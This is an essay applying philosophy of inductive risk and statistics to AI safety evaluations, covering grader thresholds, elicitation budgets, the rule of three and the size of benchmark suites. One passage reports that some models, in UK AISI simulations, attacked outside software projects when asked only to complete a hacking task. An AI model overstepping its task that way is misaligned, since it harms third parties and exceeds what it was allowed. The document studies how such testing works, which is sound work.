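Textbooks on electrodynamics list Maxwell's equations as laws and do not attach a probability to them, so Jeffrey's account, as he admitted, "bears no resemblance to our ordinary conception of science". Physicists also rely on the equations to design instruments and interpret the readings, and nobody could do physics while keeping track of a separate probability for every law those instruments depend on. Jeffrey could have said that textbooks leave out the probabilities because they are so close to 1, but that would not account for this reliance. He argued for withholding acceptance because different users need different amounts of evidence. That argument has little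 force when the evidence is strong enough for every use that anyone has in mind.

Hempel's own addition was that scientists who only want to calculate probabilities must still run tests, and must accept statements about how the tests came out. Jeffrey later worked out a rule for evidence that is itself uncertain, and it meets part of this objection. In the short test described earlier, a clean result leaves an 11% probability that the model is unsafe. A failure, which is three times as likely from an unsafe model as from a safe one, raises it to 43%. If the evaluator is only 90% sure that she graded the answers correctly and the result was clean, Jeffrey's rule takes the weighted average:

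0.9 × 11% + 0.1 × 43% ≈ 14%

So she need not accept that the result was clean. But she has taken for granted that she tested the right model, that her file of answers is complete, and that her estimates of how often safe and unsafe models pass are sound. She could assign a probability to each of these, but only by taking something else for granted. An evaluator can leave open whether the model is safe, as Jeffrey wanted, but she has to accept a good deal about her test before she can estimate the probability that the model is safe.

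### Levi's degree of caution

Isaac Levi thought that scientists do accept hypotheses and that moral stakes need not determine when. *On the Seriousness of Mistakes* (Levi 1962) rejects the view, which many had drawn from modern statistics, that accepting a hypothesis is just acting on it in pursuit of some objective. In a 1960 paper, discussed in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance* (Audi 1982), Levi compared the move from Rudner's position to Jeffrey's to "crashing into Scylla to avoid Charybdis". He argued that scientists do need some minimum probability for accepting a hypothesis, but that this doesn't mean their own values, or those of the people they serve, must set it, because the standards of scientific inference might do so.

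Levi's scientist seeks "the truth and nothing but the truth". Henschen explains that she must therefore not prefer that one answer be true rather than another, or regard one error as more serious than another. Ordinary statistical tests seem to violate the rule about errors, because researchers guard much more carefully against wrongly rejecting the tested hypothesis than against wrongly accepting it. Levi proposed that when the data do not justify rejecting the hypothesis, the scientist should suspend judgment instead of accepting it. Suspending judgment about a false hypothesis is not a mistake, so the only mistake she can make is to reject a true one, and her significance level measures how cautious she is about that. On this reading, an AI evaluator who looks for a dangerous ability and fails to find it is not justified in concluding that the ability is absent.

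In *Gambling with Truth* (1967), Levi gave an exact rule for accepting hypotheses cautiously, which Seidenfeld explains in *A retrospective on Isaac Levi*. The scientist lists the *k* possible answers to her question, exactly one of which is true, and chooses a degree of boldness *b* between 0 and 1. She rejects every answer whose probability is less than *b*/*k* and accepts that the true answer is among the rest.

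The rule comes from a trade-off between truth and information. Keeping an answer on the list raises the probability that her conclusion is true by that answer's probability. It also makes the conclusion less informative, by 1/*k* if all the answers are equally informative. The boldness *b* is the weight she gives to information relative to truth, so an answer is worth keeping when its probability is at least *b* × 1/*k*.

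Suppose an evaluator wants to know how often a model will give harmful answers to harmful requests. She divides the possible rates into four ranges and, after testing, gives them these probabilities: 0.80 for below 1 in 1,000, 0.15 for between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100, 0.04 for between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and 0.01 for anything higher. What she should accept depends on her boldness:

| Boldness | She rejects ranges with a probability below | She accepts that the rate is |
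|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | below 1 in 1,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.125 | below 1 in 100 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | below 1 in 10 |
| 0 | 0 | anything at all (she suspends judgment) |

Levi's rule also handles the lottery case, which Hempel's measure could not. With a thousand tickets, each has a 0.001 probability of winning, and the threshold *b*/*k* is at most 0.001. No ticket's probability falls below the threshold, so the scientist suspends judgment about which will win.

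The result of applying the rule depends on how the evaluator divides up the question. If she had asked only whether the rate is below 1 in 1,000, the two answers would have had probabilities of 0.80 and 0.20. At a boldness of 0.5, she would reject any answer with a probability below 0.25, so she would accept that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. With four ranges and the same boldness, she could accept only that it is below 1 in 100. Levi thought the division should reflect what the scientist wants to know. This is reasonable, but it gives a company with an interest in the answer some room to choose a question that favors the answer it wants.

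It is also unclear what should determine her boldness. The philosopher Torsten Wilholt, whom Henschen quotes, considers Levi's picture of purely scientific decisions "exaggerated and unrealistic". Henschen grants that other considerations matter but denies that they have to be moral. When physicists announced that they had found the Higgs boson, other researchers were going to build on the result, and a false announcement would have misdirected their work. This gave the physicists a good reason to be cautious that had nothing to do with public safety. People who test an AI model before its release seldom have a reason of this kind. They care about mistakes mainly because of what the model might do to people, and if they leave that out, they have little basis for deciding how bold to be.

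### Believing a claim, reasoning from it and acting on it

The two sides partly misunderstood each other because "accept" can mean several things. People usually can't change what they believe by deciding to, but they can decide to take a claim as a premise, which means using it in their reasoning for a certain purpose. Acting on the claim is a further step. A defence lawyer may think her client is guilty and still take his innocence as the premise of everything she says in court. A security team may plan on the premise that attackers will get round a model's safeguards, although nobody on the team believes they will.

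The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined acceptance as taking a claim as a premise. In 2013 Daniel Steel adopted this definition to defend Rudner against the charge that he had confused accepting a hypothesis with acting on it. Choosing a premise is a decision, and a false premise can do more damage in some kinds of reasoning than in others. The consequences of error can therefore properly affect what scientists accept, even before anyone acts and without changing what they believe. This also partly answers Jeffrey's objection, since a laboratory can accept, for the vet's purposes, that the vaccine is clean and decline to accept it for the physician's.

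Audi keeps acceptance closer to belief. In his version of Rudner's drug case, a scientist accepts that the drug is not toxic but intends to keep testing it and refuses to support its general use. The scientist would probably take the drug himself if his life depended on it. Audi writes that "one may embrace before one is ready to trust." He concludes that the scientist can use the evidence alone to decide whether to accept the hypothesis, and has to judge as a moral agent only when deciding whether the drug should go into general use.

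Cohen's sense of acceptance is the most useful for decisions about releasing AI models. A release committee needs to know which claims about the model it will reason from, and for what purpose. Its members do not need to share a belief in those claims, and the committee may never find out whether they do. Steel's argument then applies, because a premise that is good enough for planning a small trial may not be good enough for a worldwide release.

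### Can careful wording keep values out of advice?

*In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz 2013) argues that moral and political values should not help to justify scientific findings. One of Betz's reasons is that experts who build their own values into the findings take over part of a choice that belongs to elected institutions. He concedes that Rudner's argument is strong when scientists must give decision makers a plain answer, such as "this chemical causes cancer", on uncertain evidence, but he denies that they have to give one.

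Scientists can instead hedge by reporting a range, showing how the result changes under different assumptions, or saying only that something is possible or that they have been unable to refute it. Betz wants them to keep weakening their claims until they are as certain as "coal burns" or "Africa is larger than Australia", which everybody takes for granted when making decisions. In the extreme case they would admit that they don't know. Jeffrey had wanted scientists to report probabilities, but Betz thinks they can be honest about uncertainty without doing so.

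Betz takes as a model the guidance that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gives its authors. The guidance distinguishes six states of knowledge. In the poorest, scientists hardly understand the process and should say so. In better states, they may know whether a quantity will rise or fall, its order of magnitude, or its range. They can give a full probability distribution only in the best state.

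Scientists can also make their advice conditional. Henschen describes a proposal by the philosopher Gerhard Schurz for seismologists who think there is a 5% chance of a serious earthquake in the next few days. They should tell residents to leave if they think being at home in an earthquake would be at least twenty times as bad as a needless evacuation, and should not simply tell them they are safe. Schurz had in mind the 2009 earthquake in L'Aquila, Italy, after which a court sentenced several experts to prison over the reassurance the public had received. An appeal court later overturned most of the convictions.

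Douglas has objected to solutions like Betz's on the ground that a statement of uncertainty can itself be wrong, so somebody must judge whether it is accurate enough. Betz replies that a sufficiently weak statement carries no doubt that matters in practice. Such statements do exist, and "The model gave no harmful answer in this test" is one of them, or nearly so. But a release committee can do very little with it, because the committee wants to know about requests that nobody has tested. Each step towards a useful claim about those requests brings back some risk of error, and an evaluator has to decide how far to go. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, Stephen John's reply to Betz, argues that the IPCC, Betz's main example, still has to "translate" claims and so has not escaped Rudner's argument.

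In 2012 Katie Steele revived Rudner's conclusion in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments* by examining how advisers have to communicate. Policy makers often want results on a standard scale with a few steps, and what a scientist believes may not match any of them. The scientist then has to choose the step that misrepresents her belief in the less harmful way, which is a value judgment. AI companies face the same problem when they describe a risk as "low" or "very low".

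Betz could answer that the scientist should refuse the scale and describe her belief in full. That is sometimes possible, but not for an adviser who has to fill in someone else's form, and a reader with forty risks to compare may have good reason to insist on the form.

### One test result in five reports

Suppose the model passes the short test. The odds that it is unsafe are then 1 to 8, a probability of about 11%, and the evaluator has to write this up for the people who will decide whether to release it.

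An evaluator who follows Rudner gives a verdict and states the value judgment behind it: "We do not accept that the model is safe enough. We consider an unsafe release twenty times as bad as a needless delay, so we required odds of 20 to 1 that the model is safe, but the evidence gives odds of 8 to 1."

Jeffrey would have an evaluator write only that "on this evidence, the probability that the model is unsafe is about 11%". Following Schurz's pattern, she could add that anyone who thinks releasing an unsafe model is less than eight times as bad as a delay should favour release.

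If she followed Levi, she would treat "safe enough" and "unsafe" as the two possible answers and state how bold she was being. At a boldness of 0.2, she would reject only answers with a probability below 10%, so she would suspend judgment. At 0.3, the threshold rises to 15%, so she would reject "unsafe" and accept that the model is safe enough. Neither conclusion is advice about whether to release the model.

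Betz would want an evaluation report to state its assumptions, for example: "The model passed. If unsafe models pass this test 40% of the time and safe ones 80%, the result halves the odds that the model is unsafe. We did not test long conversations and cannot rule out harm in them."

The problem Steele describes arises when the company's form has one box for "low" risk, up to 10%, and another for "moderate" risk, above 10%. If the evaluator's probability were exactly 11%, she would tick "moderate" without further thought. But she is unsure of her starting odds, which could be anywhere between 1:6 and 1:3, so her final probability is somewhere between 8% and 14%. She ticks "moderate" because she thinks it would be worse for readers to underestimate the risk than to overestimate it. If she prints the range and this reason beside the box, a reader who weighs the two errors differently can still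 reach his own answer.

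## Do value judgments enter before the evidence is weighed?

All five reports start from the fact that the model passed. Before that result existed, someone had to choose the requests, decide how hard to push the model, and mark each answer as harmful or harmless. Hempel placed inductive risk at the point where scientists accept or reject a hypothesis. Douglas (2000) argues in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that it also arises at each of the earlier steps, because scientists can make a mistake at any of them and that mistake may harm other people.

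She agrees with Hempel that once the evidence and the background assumptions are settled, value judgments have no part in determining whether the evidence supports the hypothesis. She disagrees with him about how scientists settle the evidence and the assumptions in the first place.

If she is right, there is a problem with Jeffrey's proposal, in which the laboratory reports a probability and leaves the physician and the vet to weigh the consequences. If the laboratory counted all twenty of its doubtful readings as clean, the probability it reports already depends on twenty decisions about which mistake to risk. The physician can't reverse those decisions because she doesn't know about them.

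Douglas's evidence comes from research on dioxin, a toxic byproduct of bleaching paper pulp with chlorine. Researchers may not deliberately expose people to it, so regulators have relied heavily on experiments with rats.

### Choosing a method

Some rats develop tumours even without dioxin, so toxicologists attribute tumours to a dose only if the dosed rats have significantly more of them than undosed controls. A stricter standard of significance produces fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. False alarms lead to needlessly tight regulation, which costs industry money, while missed effects lead to loose regulation, which harms public health.

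Experimenters usually set each dose ten times higher than the last, so if they overlook a real effect at one dose, the apparent safe dose will be at least ten times too high. Larger groups of rats would reduce both kinds of error. But a two-year cancer study with only 200 rats costs about $3 million, according to Douglas, so researchers have to balance one kind of error against the other in the groups they can afford.

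### Three readings of the same slides

In 1978 the toxicologist Richard Kociba and others at Dow Chemical published the first long-term cancer study of dioxin. They had fed it to rats for two years, and the livers of the female rats, which pathologists examined on microscope slides, became central to dioxin regulation. Robert Squire re-read the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1990 a panel of seven pathologists read them again at the request of the paper industry. The table gives the number of female rats that each reading found to have liver tumours, benign or malignant:

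| Daily dose, in nanograms per kilogram of body weight | 1978, Dow | 1980, for the EPA | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (controls) | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

At the middle dose, Squire found three times as many rats with tumours as the 1990 panel did. Nobody had repeated the experiment.

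The 1990 panel used new categories that specialists had drawn up in the 1980s to make abnormal rat livers easier to classify. Its members still disagreed and had to vote. They called four votes out of seven a "consensus", so a slide that split the panel four to three could count the same as a unanimous one.

The counts may have changed because the newer categories were better, so the change doesn't prove that anyone favoured a client. Douglas argues that a pathologist still has to classify borderline slides. If she calls them all harmless, she will miss some cancers and make dioxin look safer than it is, and if she calls them all cancers, she will make it look more dangerous than it is.

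Douglas supports hiding from the pathologists which rats received which dose. A pathologist who tended to call borderline slides harmless would then do so for dosed rats and controls alike, and the difference between the groups would stay roughly the same. But Douglas explains that blinding could not fully work here, because dioxin had visibly damaged the livers at the two higher doses. An experienced pathologist could recognise those slides, which included most of the borderline cases.

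EPA's *Carcinogenicity of TCDD in Animals* (2003), a draft review of dioxin (TCDD), compares all three readings and finds that they give the same lowest dose with a detectable effect on liver tumours, 10 nanograms. They differ more about the size of the effect. At that dose, the share of rats with tumours exceeded the share among the controls by about 30 percentage points in the 1978 reading, 35 in the 1980 reading and 16 in the 1990 reading. The choice of reading would not have changed a regulator's estimate of where the effect became visible, but it could have changed the estimate of dioxin's potency by a factor of two.

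Potency was what regulators in Maine needed, and Douglas writes that the 1990 reading led the state to relax its regulation. Boyle (1994), in *Fish consumption, exposure to dioxin, and health risk assessments*, describes what happened when the state then tried to write a rule for its paper mills. Boyle is an economist who had worked as a consultant for the mills. The proposed limit on dioxin in waste water came from a formula:

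limit = (acceptable risk × body weight) ÷ (cancer potency × fish eaten per day × build-up of dioxin in fish)

If a new reading of the slides halves the estimated potency, the limit doubles. At hearings in 1992, the mills supported a limit of 0.5 parts per quadrillion, and an environmental group argued for 0.01. The two sides disagreed about potency, the acceptable risk (one cancer in 100,000 people or one in a million), and how much fish people ate (6.5 grams a day or 32.4). The last two differences multiply to about fifty, which is the whole gap between the two limits. The slides therefore seem to have mattered less than the open disagreements about risk and fish. The Portland Press Herald (1993) reported in *The Maine Board of Environmental Protection has dropped plans* that the state board gave up its plan for a limit in March 1993 and decided to wait for a federal reassessment.

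Still, the formula illustrates Douglas's worry. The acceptable risk is a separate term, so a board member who thought one in 100,000 too high could substitute one in a million and see how the limit changed. But there is no separate term for the borderline slides, so a member who thought the pathologists had been too quick to call them harmless could only dispute the potency figure as a whole.

### Is there a safe dose?

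Even when scientists agreed on the counts, they had to interpret them. None of the readings showed a significant increase in tumours at 1 nanogram, which scientists could explain differently under two rival assumptions.

Toxicologists traditionally assume that every poison has a threshold, a dose below which it does nothing. Scientists who study radiation assume that a smaller dose makes cancer less likely but never impossible, because a single particle can damage a cell and start a tumour. Dioxin doesn't fit either model neatly, because it appears to promote the growth of cells that are already cancerous without damaging DNA itself.

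Defenders of a threshold pointed out that the tumours went together with liver damage. In the 1990 reading, 8 of the 9 livers with tumours at the middle dose showed damage, and so did all 18 at the highest dose. If the damage causes the tumours, a dose too small to cause damage should cause no tumours. Critics replied that the two might occur together without one causing the other. The EPA review gives the critics some support. Male rats also suffer liver damage from high doses but don't get liver tumours, so something else must be involved.

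The critics also doubted that the experiment could have detected a small effect. If 1 nanogram gave cancer to one extra rat in a hundred, a group of fifty would contain, on average, half an extra case. Nobody could distinguish that from the tumours that occur anyway. The same risk in a population of ten million people would mean 100,000 extra cancers.

According to Douglas, countries that assumed a threshold set limits about 100 times higher than countries that did not. She concludes that scientists who choose between the two models should consider which mistake would be worse. But the advice of Jeffrey and Betz works best here, because a scientist can calculate the limit under each model, give the reasons for each, and let the regulator choose. Doing that for each of several hundred slides would be much harder.

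### Direct and indirect roles for values

Douglas distinguishes two roles that values can play in a decision, which answers a critic who might fear that she lets scientists find whatever they want to find. In the direct role, a value is itself a reason for the choice. For example, researchers refuse to experiment on people without their consent because doing so would wrong those people, even if the data were perfect. In the indirect role, a value only helps determine how much evidence is enough, based on the harm that a mistake would do.

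Douglas allows values a direct role when scientists choose what to study, rule out unethical methods or decide how to use their results. She allows them only an indirect role when scientists judge what is true. A pathologist may call a doubtful slide cancerous because she thinks a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm, but not because she dislikes paper mills.

Magnus (2021), in *The scope of inductive risk*, draws the distinction more exactly. He thinks the two roles involve different values, whereas Douglas's wording suggests that the same values play both roles. In his example, it would be bad for him to have cancer, but good for him to believe that he has cancer if he does. Only the second value, which concerns belief given the facts, can properly affect how much evidence he requires.

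We can tell the roles apart by imagining that the evidence improves. Douglas notes that when scientists have almost no chance of being wrong, the consequences of a mistake hardly matter. A value in the indirect role therefore loses its influence as doubt disappears. For example, a pathologist who cares only about avoiding errors will call an obviously healthy liver healthy. If she still calls it cancerous, she is letting her wishes decide the diagnosis.

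The test doesn't help an outsider judge borderline cases. Suppose an AI company asks an employee to grade a model's answers, and he marks the doubtful ones as harmless. He may want the model to pass, which is the direct role, or he may sincerely think that a needless delay would be a serious loss, which is the indirect role. His grades could be the same either way, so an outsider couldn't use them to identify his motive. Even the second motive leaves open whose losses he should count, because the company loses most from a delay and strangers suffer most of the harm he misses. Douglas's distinction excludes wishful thinking but doesn't answer that question.

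### Fixing two error rates in advance

The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson devised a test that makes the balance between errors explicit. Kubiak, Kawalec and Kiersztyn (2021) explain how it works in *Neyman-Pearson Hypothesis Testing, Epistemic Reliability and Pragmatic Value-Laden Asymmetric Error Risks*. Before collecting data, the researcher chooses the significance level, α, which is her chance of rejecting the hypothesis if it is true. Her chance of accepting the hypothesis when a specified alternative is true, β, depends on α, the sample size, how much the data vary, and how far the alternative is from the hypothesis.

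Suppose an evaluator could tolerate a model that gives harmful answers to 1% of a certain kind of request, but not to 5%. She plans to send 100 requests and has to decide how many harmful answers will count as failure. If three or more count as failure, a 1% model has about an 8% chance of failing and a 5% model has about a 12% chance of passing. If she requires four or more, the first error falls to about 2% and the second rises to about 26%. With 200 requests and failure set at six or more, the errors would be about 2% and 6%, but she would have to collect twice as many answers and still choose a limit.

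Neyman thought the choice was practical. He wrote that the two errors nearly always differ in importance and that researchers must consider this when they pick a test. For him, accepting a hypothesis meant taking one action instead of another, and it did not commit anyone to a belief. Others want to use the tests to find out what is true. The philosopher Deborah Mayo and the economist Aris Spanos interpret a test result as evidence, which is strong if the test would probably have shown that the hypothesis was false had it been false.

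Kubiak and colleagues ask how well the method leads to true conclusions if researchers set the error rates for practical reasons. They conclude that it does not even guarantee more true conclusions than false ones unless true and false hypotheses are equally common among those tested. They argue that when unequal error rates make this problem worse, no adjustment to the method can fix it.

Suppose 40 of 1,000 chemicals cause cancer, and scientists test each one with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 20% chance of a miss. They will correctly identify 32 of the 40 carcinogens and raise false alarms for 48 of the other 960 chemicals, so most of their alarms will be false. If they cut the false-alarm rate to 1% and the miss rate rises to 40%, they will identify 24 carcinogens and raise about 10 false alarms. Most of their alarms will then be true, but they will miss 16 carcinogens instead of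 8.

Someone who cares only about truth still has to choose between these tests. The second test's alarms are more trustworthy, but the first finds more of the carcinogens. Magnus points out that believing truths and avoiding falsehoods are both respectable aims of inquiry, and that the theory of knowledge doesn't determine how to trade one against the other. So I side with Neyman about the choice of error rates. But Mayo and Spanos are right that once someone has chosen a test, how often it goes wrong is a fact, and people need that fact to interpret the result.

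### Can a convention keep values out?

Few researchers weigh the errors each time, and some philosophers think that a conventional significance level such as 5% protects science from the values of individuals. Levi thinks a scientist can take her standard of evidence from the accepted rules of inference without consulting her own moral views. Wilholt rejects Levi's picture of purely scientific decisions but defends shared conventions because they make trust possible. A reader can't know the values of every laboratory, but she can rely on their results if she knows they all applied the same standard. On this view, a researcher who quietly departs from the standard to get the result he prefers is biased, whatever his reasons.

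That is a good argument for having a convention, but it doesn't show that the usual one is right. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined*, discusses medical trials that compare a new treatment with an old one. Researchers usually allow a 5% chance of wrongly preferring the new treatment when the two are equally good, and a 10–20% chance of missing a real improvement. Manski points out that the theory of testing provides no reason for these figures, and that they don't reflect how much patients lose from each error. In toxicology, Douglas cites the philosopher Carl Cranor, who argues that the usual standards miss too many harmful chemicals and that these misses do society more harm than false alarms do.

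Magnus agrees with the defenders of convention that a scientist's conclusions need not reflect her own values. A student may apply the 5% level because her teacher told her to, without knowing that it trades one error against another. A physicist can use a Geiger counter without learning what compromises its designers made, and people who rely on secret software could not discover its compromises if they tried. But somebody usually chose those compromises, and the student's result reflects the values of the statisticians and institutions that established the convention, perhaps decades ago. Magnus borrows the term "value inertia" for this persistence of old choices. Sometimes, though, an engineer with a deadline shipped whatever worked, and the balance between errors reflects nobody's values.

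He wants institutions to be able to revisit a convention when its use or people's values have changed, but he doesn't want scientists to reopen every old choice, which would leave them no time for research. His position seems the right answer to Levi and Wilholt. A convention sets one balance between errors for everyone, which stops individual researchers from adjusting the standard to suit themselves.

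### Grading a model's answers

An AI evaluator faces the pathologists' problem whenever she has to decide whether an answer is harmful. Suppose a model has produced 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are truly harmful, and she can set her automatic grader to be lenient or strict:

| | Harmful outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Reported rate of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient grader | 12 of 20 | 5 of 980 | 1.7% |
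| Strict grader | 19 of 20 | 60 of 980 | 7.9% |

The true rate is 2%. The lenient figure comes close only because its eight misses and five false alarms nearly cancel out, and with a different model they might not. The strict setting catches seven more harmful outputs but wrongly flags 55 more harmless ones. If each flag counts equally, switching to it is worthwhile only if a miss is at least about eight times as bad as a false alarm. The evaluator can't avoid this comparison by keeping the software's default setting, because the designers may have chosen that setting to moderate a children's game, where wrongly blocking a message did little harm.

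The choice of test cases can change the score just as much. Suppose the model gives harmful answers to 1% of plainly worded requests and to 10% of requests disguised as fiction. Its overall rate will be 1.9% if a tenth of the test requests are disguised and 5.5% if half are. Neither mix is a mistake, so an evaluator who doesn't know how people will use the model has to decide whether she would rather overstate the danger or understate it.

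The evaluator must also decide when to stop elicitation, the effort to draw out what a model can do by, for example, giving it better tools, rewording the task or allowing more attempts. Suppose a model solves one of twenty hacking tasks when it has ten attempts at each, and six when it has a thousand. An evaluator with a small budget would report the first figure and might miss a dangerous ability. One with a very large budget might credit the model with an ability that no real attacker could afford to draw out, and the company might then restrict the model unnecessarily. The size of the budget therefore helps determine which error is more likely.

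### Does it help to publish both settings?

The evaluator could report the lenient and the strict figures together, but a reader who saw only "1.7% or 7.9%" would learn little. The error rates make the figures far more useful. The lenient grader misses 40% of harmful outputs and flags about 0.5% of harmless ones, while the strict grader misses 5% and flags about 6.1%. A reader who knows these rates can work back to the true rate of harm:

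true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (1 − miss rate − false-alarm rate)

The numerator removes the flags that the grader would raise even if every output were harmless, and the denominator allows for the harmful outputs it misses. With unrounded error rates, both settings give 2%:

lenient: (0.0170 − 0.0051) ÷ (1 − 0.40 − 0.0051) ≈ 0.02

strict: (0.0790 − 0.0612) ÷ (1 − 0.05 − 0.0612) ≈ 0.02

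So the evaluator's choice of setting need not affect what her readers conclude about the model. This restores much of Hempel's separation between confirmation and acceptance. It also guards against a committee adding its own caution to a figure without knowing that it is high because the grader was strict.

However, the correction depends on accurate error rates. Measuring them requires people to label a sample of outputs by hand, and graders who know one model well may be less accurate on the next. If the lenient grader's false-alarm rate on a new model were 1% instead of 0.5%, the same reported figure of 1.7% would correspond to a true rate of about 1.2%.

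The people who label the sample can also disagree about what "harmful" means. If three of seven reviewers think that a general explanation of lock-picking is harmful, they may understand the answer and still disagree with the other four about what a model should be allowed to say. An error rate can't correct for this kind of disagreement. The evaluator can publish the definition she used, some borderline examples and the split votes, which would give readers more information than the bare majorities of the 1990 pathologists.

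Similar disclosures help with the other two choices. Separate scores for plain and disguised requests let a reader calculate the average for any mix of the two. A graph of success against the number of attempts shows whether the model was still improving when the evaluator stopped. But nobody can calculate a score for a kind of request that the test left out. If the evaluator never tried long conversations, she can only report that, and a reader who worries about them will have to ask for another test.

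## How strongly does a clean test result support the claim that a model is safe?

Suppose the evaluator has graded all 520 answers correctly and found none harmful. Suppose too that her requests are a random sample of the harmful requests the model will receive in use, and that each answer is independent of the others. These last two assumptions are favorable to the test, but they let us calculate the strength of the evidence with simple arithmetic.

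If a model answers a share *p* of such requests harmfully, the chance that any one answer is harmless is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* answers are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Dividing this chance for an unsafe model by the same chance for a safe one gives:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − unsafe rate) ÷ (1 − safe rate)]ⁿ

Kaur compares an unsafe model with one that does harm half as often, because developers' safety reports most commonly claim a reduction of that size. If the two rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the unsafe model has a 59% chance of a clean result on 520 requests and the safe model has a 77% chance. The likelihood ratio is about 0.77, so a clean result would lower a developer's probability that its model is unsafe only from 20% to 16%.

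If the unsafe model's rate is 1% and the safe model's is 0.5%, the same clean result is strong evidence of safety. The unsafe model would get it about 0.5% of the time and the safe model about 7% of the time, so the likelihood ratio is 0.073. The developer's odds that the model is unsafe would fall nearly fourteenfold, from 1:4 to about 1:55.

The difference comes from how many harmful answers the evaluator should expect. Over 520 requests at the higher rates, an unsafe model would give an average of 2.6 more harmful answers than a safe one. At the lower rates it would give only 0.26 more, so a clean result does little to distinguish the two. Comparing the 0.1% model with one that never gives a harmful answer improves the ratio only to 0.59.

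### The rule of three

An evaluator who doesn't want to choose two rates can instead work out which rates would make her clean result unlikely. She solves (1 − *p*)⁵²⁰ = 0.05 and gets *p* = 0.57%, or about one harmful answer in 174. A model with a higher rate would give 520 harmless answers in a row less than 5% of the time. Statisticians call 0.57% the 95% upper confidence bound.

Under the rule of three, a shortcut that Hanley and Lippman-Hand set out in a medical journal in 1983, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate *p* is about 3/*n* if nothing goes wrong in *n* trials. The exact bound solves (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p* when *p* is small, so the equation reduces to *np* = 3. For 520 requests the rule gives 0.58%.

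The developer in the running example wanted to claim that its model gives harmful answers to fewer than one in a thousand harmful requests. To rule out a higher rate with 95% confidence, it would need about 3,000 clean answers, but it has 520.

The 0.57% bound is based on how often the test would catch models with higher rates. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this model's true rate is below 0.57%, because that probability also depends on prior odds. If the developer's last three models all had rates near 1%, the developer could reasonably still think there is more than a 5% chance that this model's rate is above the bound.

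The rule is useful for checking comparisons between models. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested whether OpenAI's models would attack outside software projects when asked only to complete a hacking evaluation. AISI simulated every action (*GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations*, 2026). *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol completed an attack in 6.3% of runs, while GPT-5.5 completed none in a smaller set of tests. If that smaller set had contained 40 runs, the upper bound on GPT-5.5's attack rate would be about 7%, so its clean result would not show that it behaved better than GPT-5.6 Sol.

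### Eight test suites

Kaur used this arithmetic to audit eight widely used evaluation suites. She calculated how often a model with a given harm rate would get a clean result anyway, which she calls the false-certification probability:

| True harm rate | Chance of a clean result on 520 prompts | Chance of a clean result on 2,100 prompts | Prompts needed to bring that chance down to about 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
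| 1% | 0.5% | almost 0 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 59.4% | 12.2% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 94.9% | 81.1% | 29,956 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 97.9% | 299,572 |

The largest of the eight suites has 2,100 prompts. Seven of the suites are big enough to meet the 5% standard for a harm rate of 1%, but none is big enough for a rate of 0.1%. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would get a clean result on StrongREJECT, which has 313 prompts, 73% of the time.

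A test suite can be large enough to show that a new model's harm rate is below 1% but too small to show that the new model is safer than the old one, because comparing two models takes more prompts. Kaur simulated how often each suite would detect the difference between a model with a 1% harm rate and one with a 0.5% rate. Detection ranged from 15% of the time for the smallest suite to 59% for the largest, and a developer would need about 3,700 prompts per model to reach 80%.

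The number of prompts is the only property of each suite that enters the audit's calculation, and Kaur based her assumed harm rates on published estimates, which are sparse. One of the eight suites, XSTest, uses 250 harmless prompts to test whether models refuse too much, so results on those prompts can't put an upper limit on the rate of harmful answers. Another is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur acknowledges this but defends the comparison because people cite all eight to support the same kind of claim about deployment. Changing her assumptions would change the exact percentages, but not the broad finding that these suites are about the right size for common harms and far too small for rare ones.

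Larger test sets would not always solve the problem. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent prompts, a clean result can't halve the odds of danger when the harm rate is below about 1 in 72,000. Kaur thinks that for any harm this rare, developers should stop asking for larger test sets and rely on other evidence. She doesn't claim that models help with biological or nuclear weapons this rarely, since those rates are largely unmeasured.

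### When one failure outweighs a clean sheet

Suppose that one of the 520 answers had been harmful. For a single harmful answer, the likelihood ratio is the ratio for 519 harmless answers multiplied by two, because the unsafe model is twice as likely as the safe one to give the harmful one. The results for a range of harm rates are:

| Unsafe model's harm rate (the safe model's is half) | Likelihood ratio of a clean result | Likelihood ratio of one harmful answer |
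|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| 0.5% | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| 0.1% | 0.77 | 1.54 |
| 0.01% | 0.97 | 1.95 |

When harm is rare, a clean result barely changes the odds, but one harmful answer nearly doubles them. Kaur calculates that for 520 prompts, the two results are equally strong evidence at a harm rate of about 0.13%, and a clean result is stronger only above that rate. She offers this in reply to critics who think safety benchmarks are nearly worthless.

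The reply is right about the strength of a clean result but overstates the contrast. If the less safe model's rate of harmful answers is above about 0.27%, one harmful answer also favours the safe model. A model with a 1% rate would give about five harmful answers in 520, so an evaluator who finds only one has reason to be reassured. A clean result outweighs an opposing failure only for rates between about 0.13% and 0.27%.

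A single failure matters much more when the hypothesis is about what a model *can* do. If a model writes a working exploit for a security flaw and evaluators can reproduce it, they have very good evidence of the ability, whatever the size of the test. The main risk is that their check for a working exploit is wrong. If such checks go wrong one time in a hundred, Kaur's formula gives a likelihood ratio of about 100. A clean result is much weaker evidence that the model lacks the ability if the ability rarely shows itself, because even a capable model would usually produce no working exploit.

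### Prompts that resemble each other

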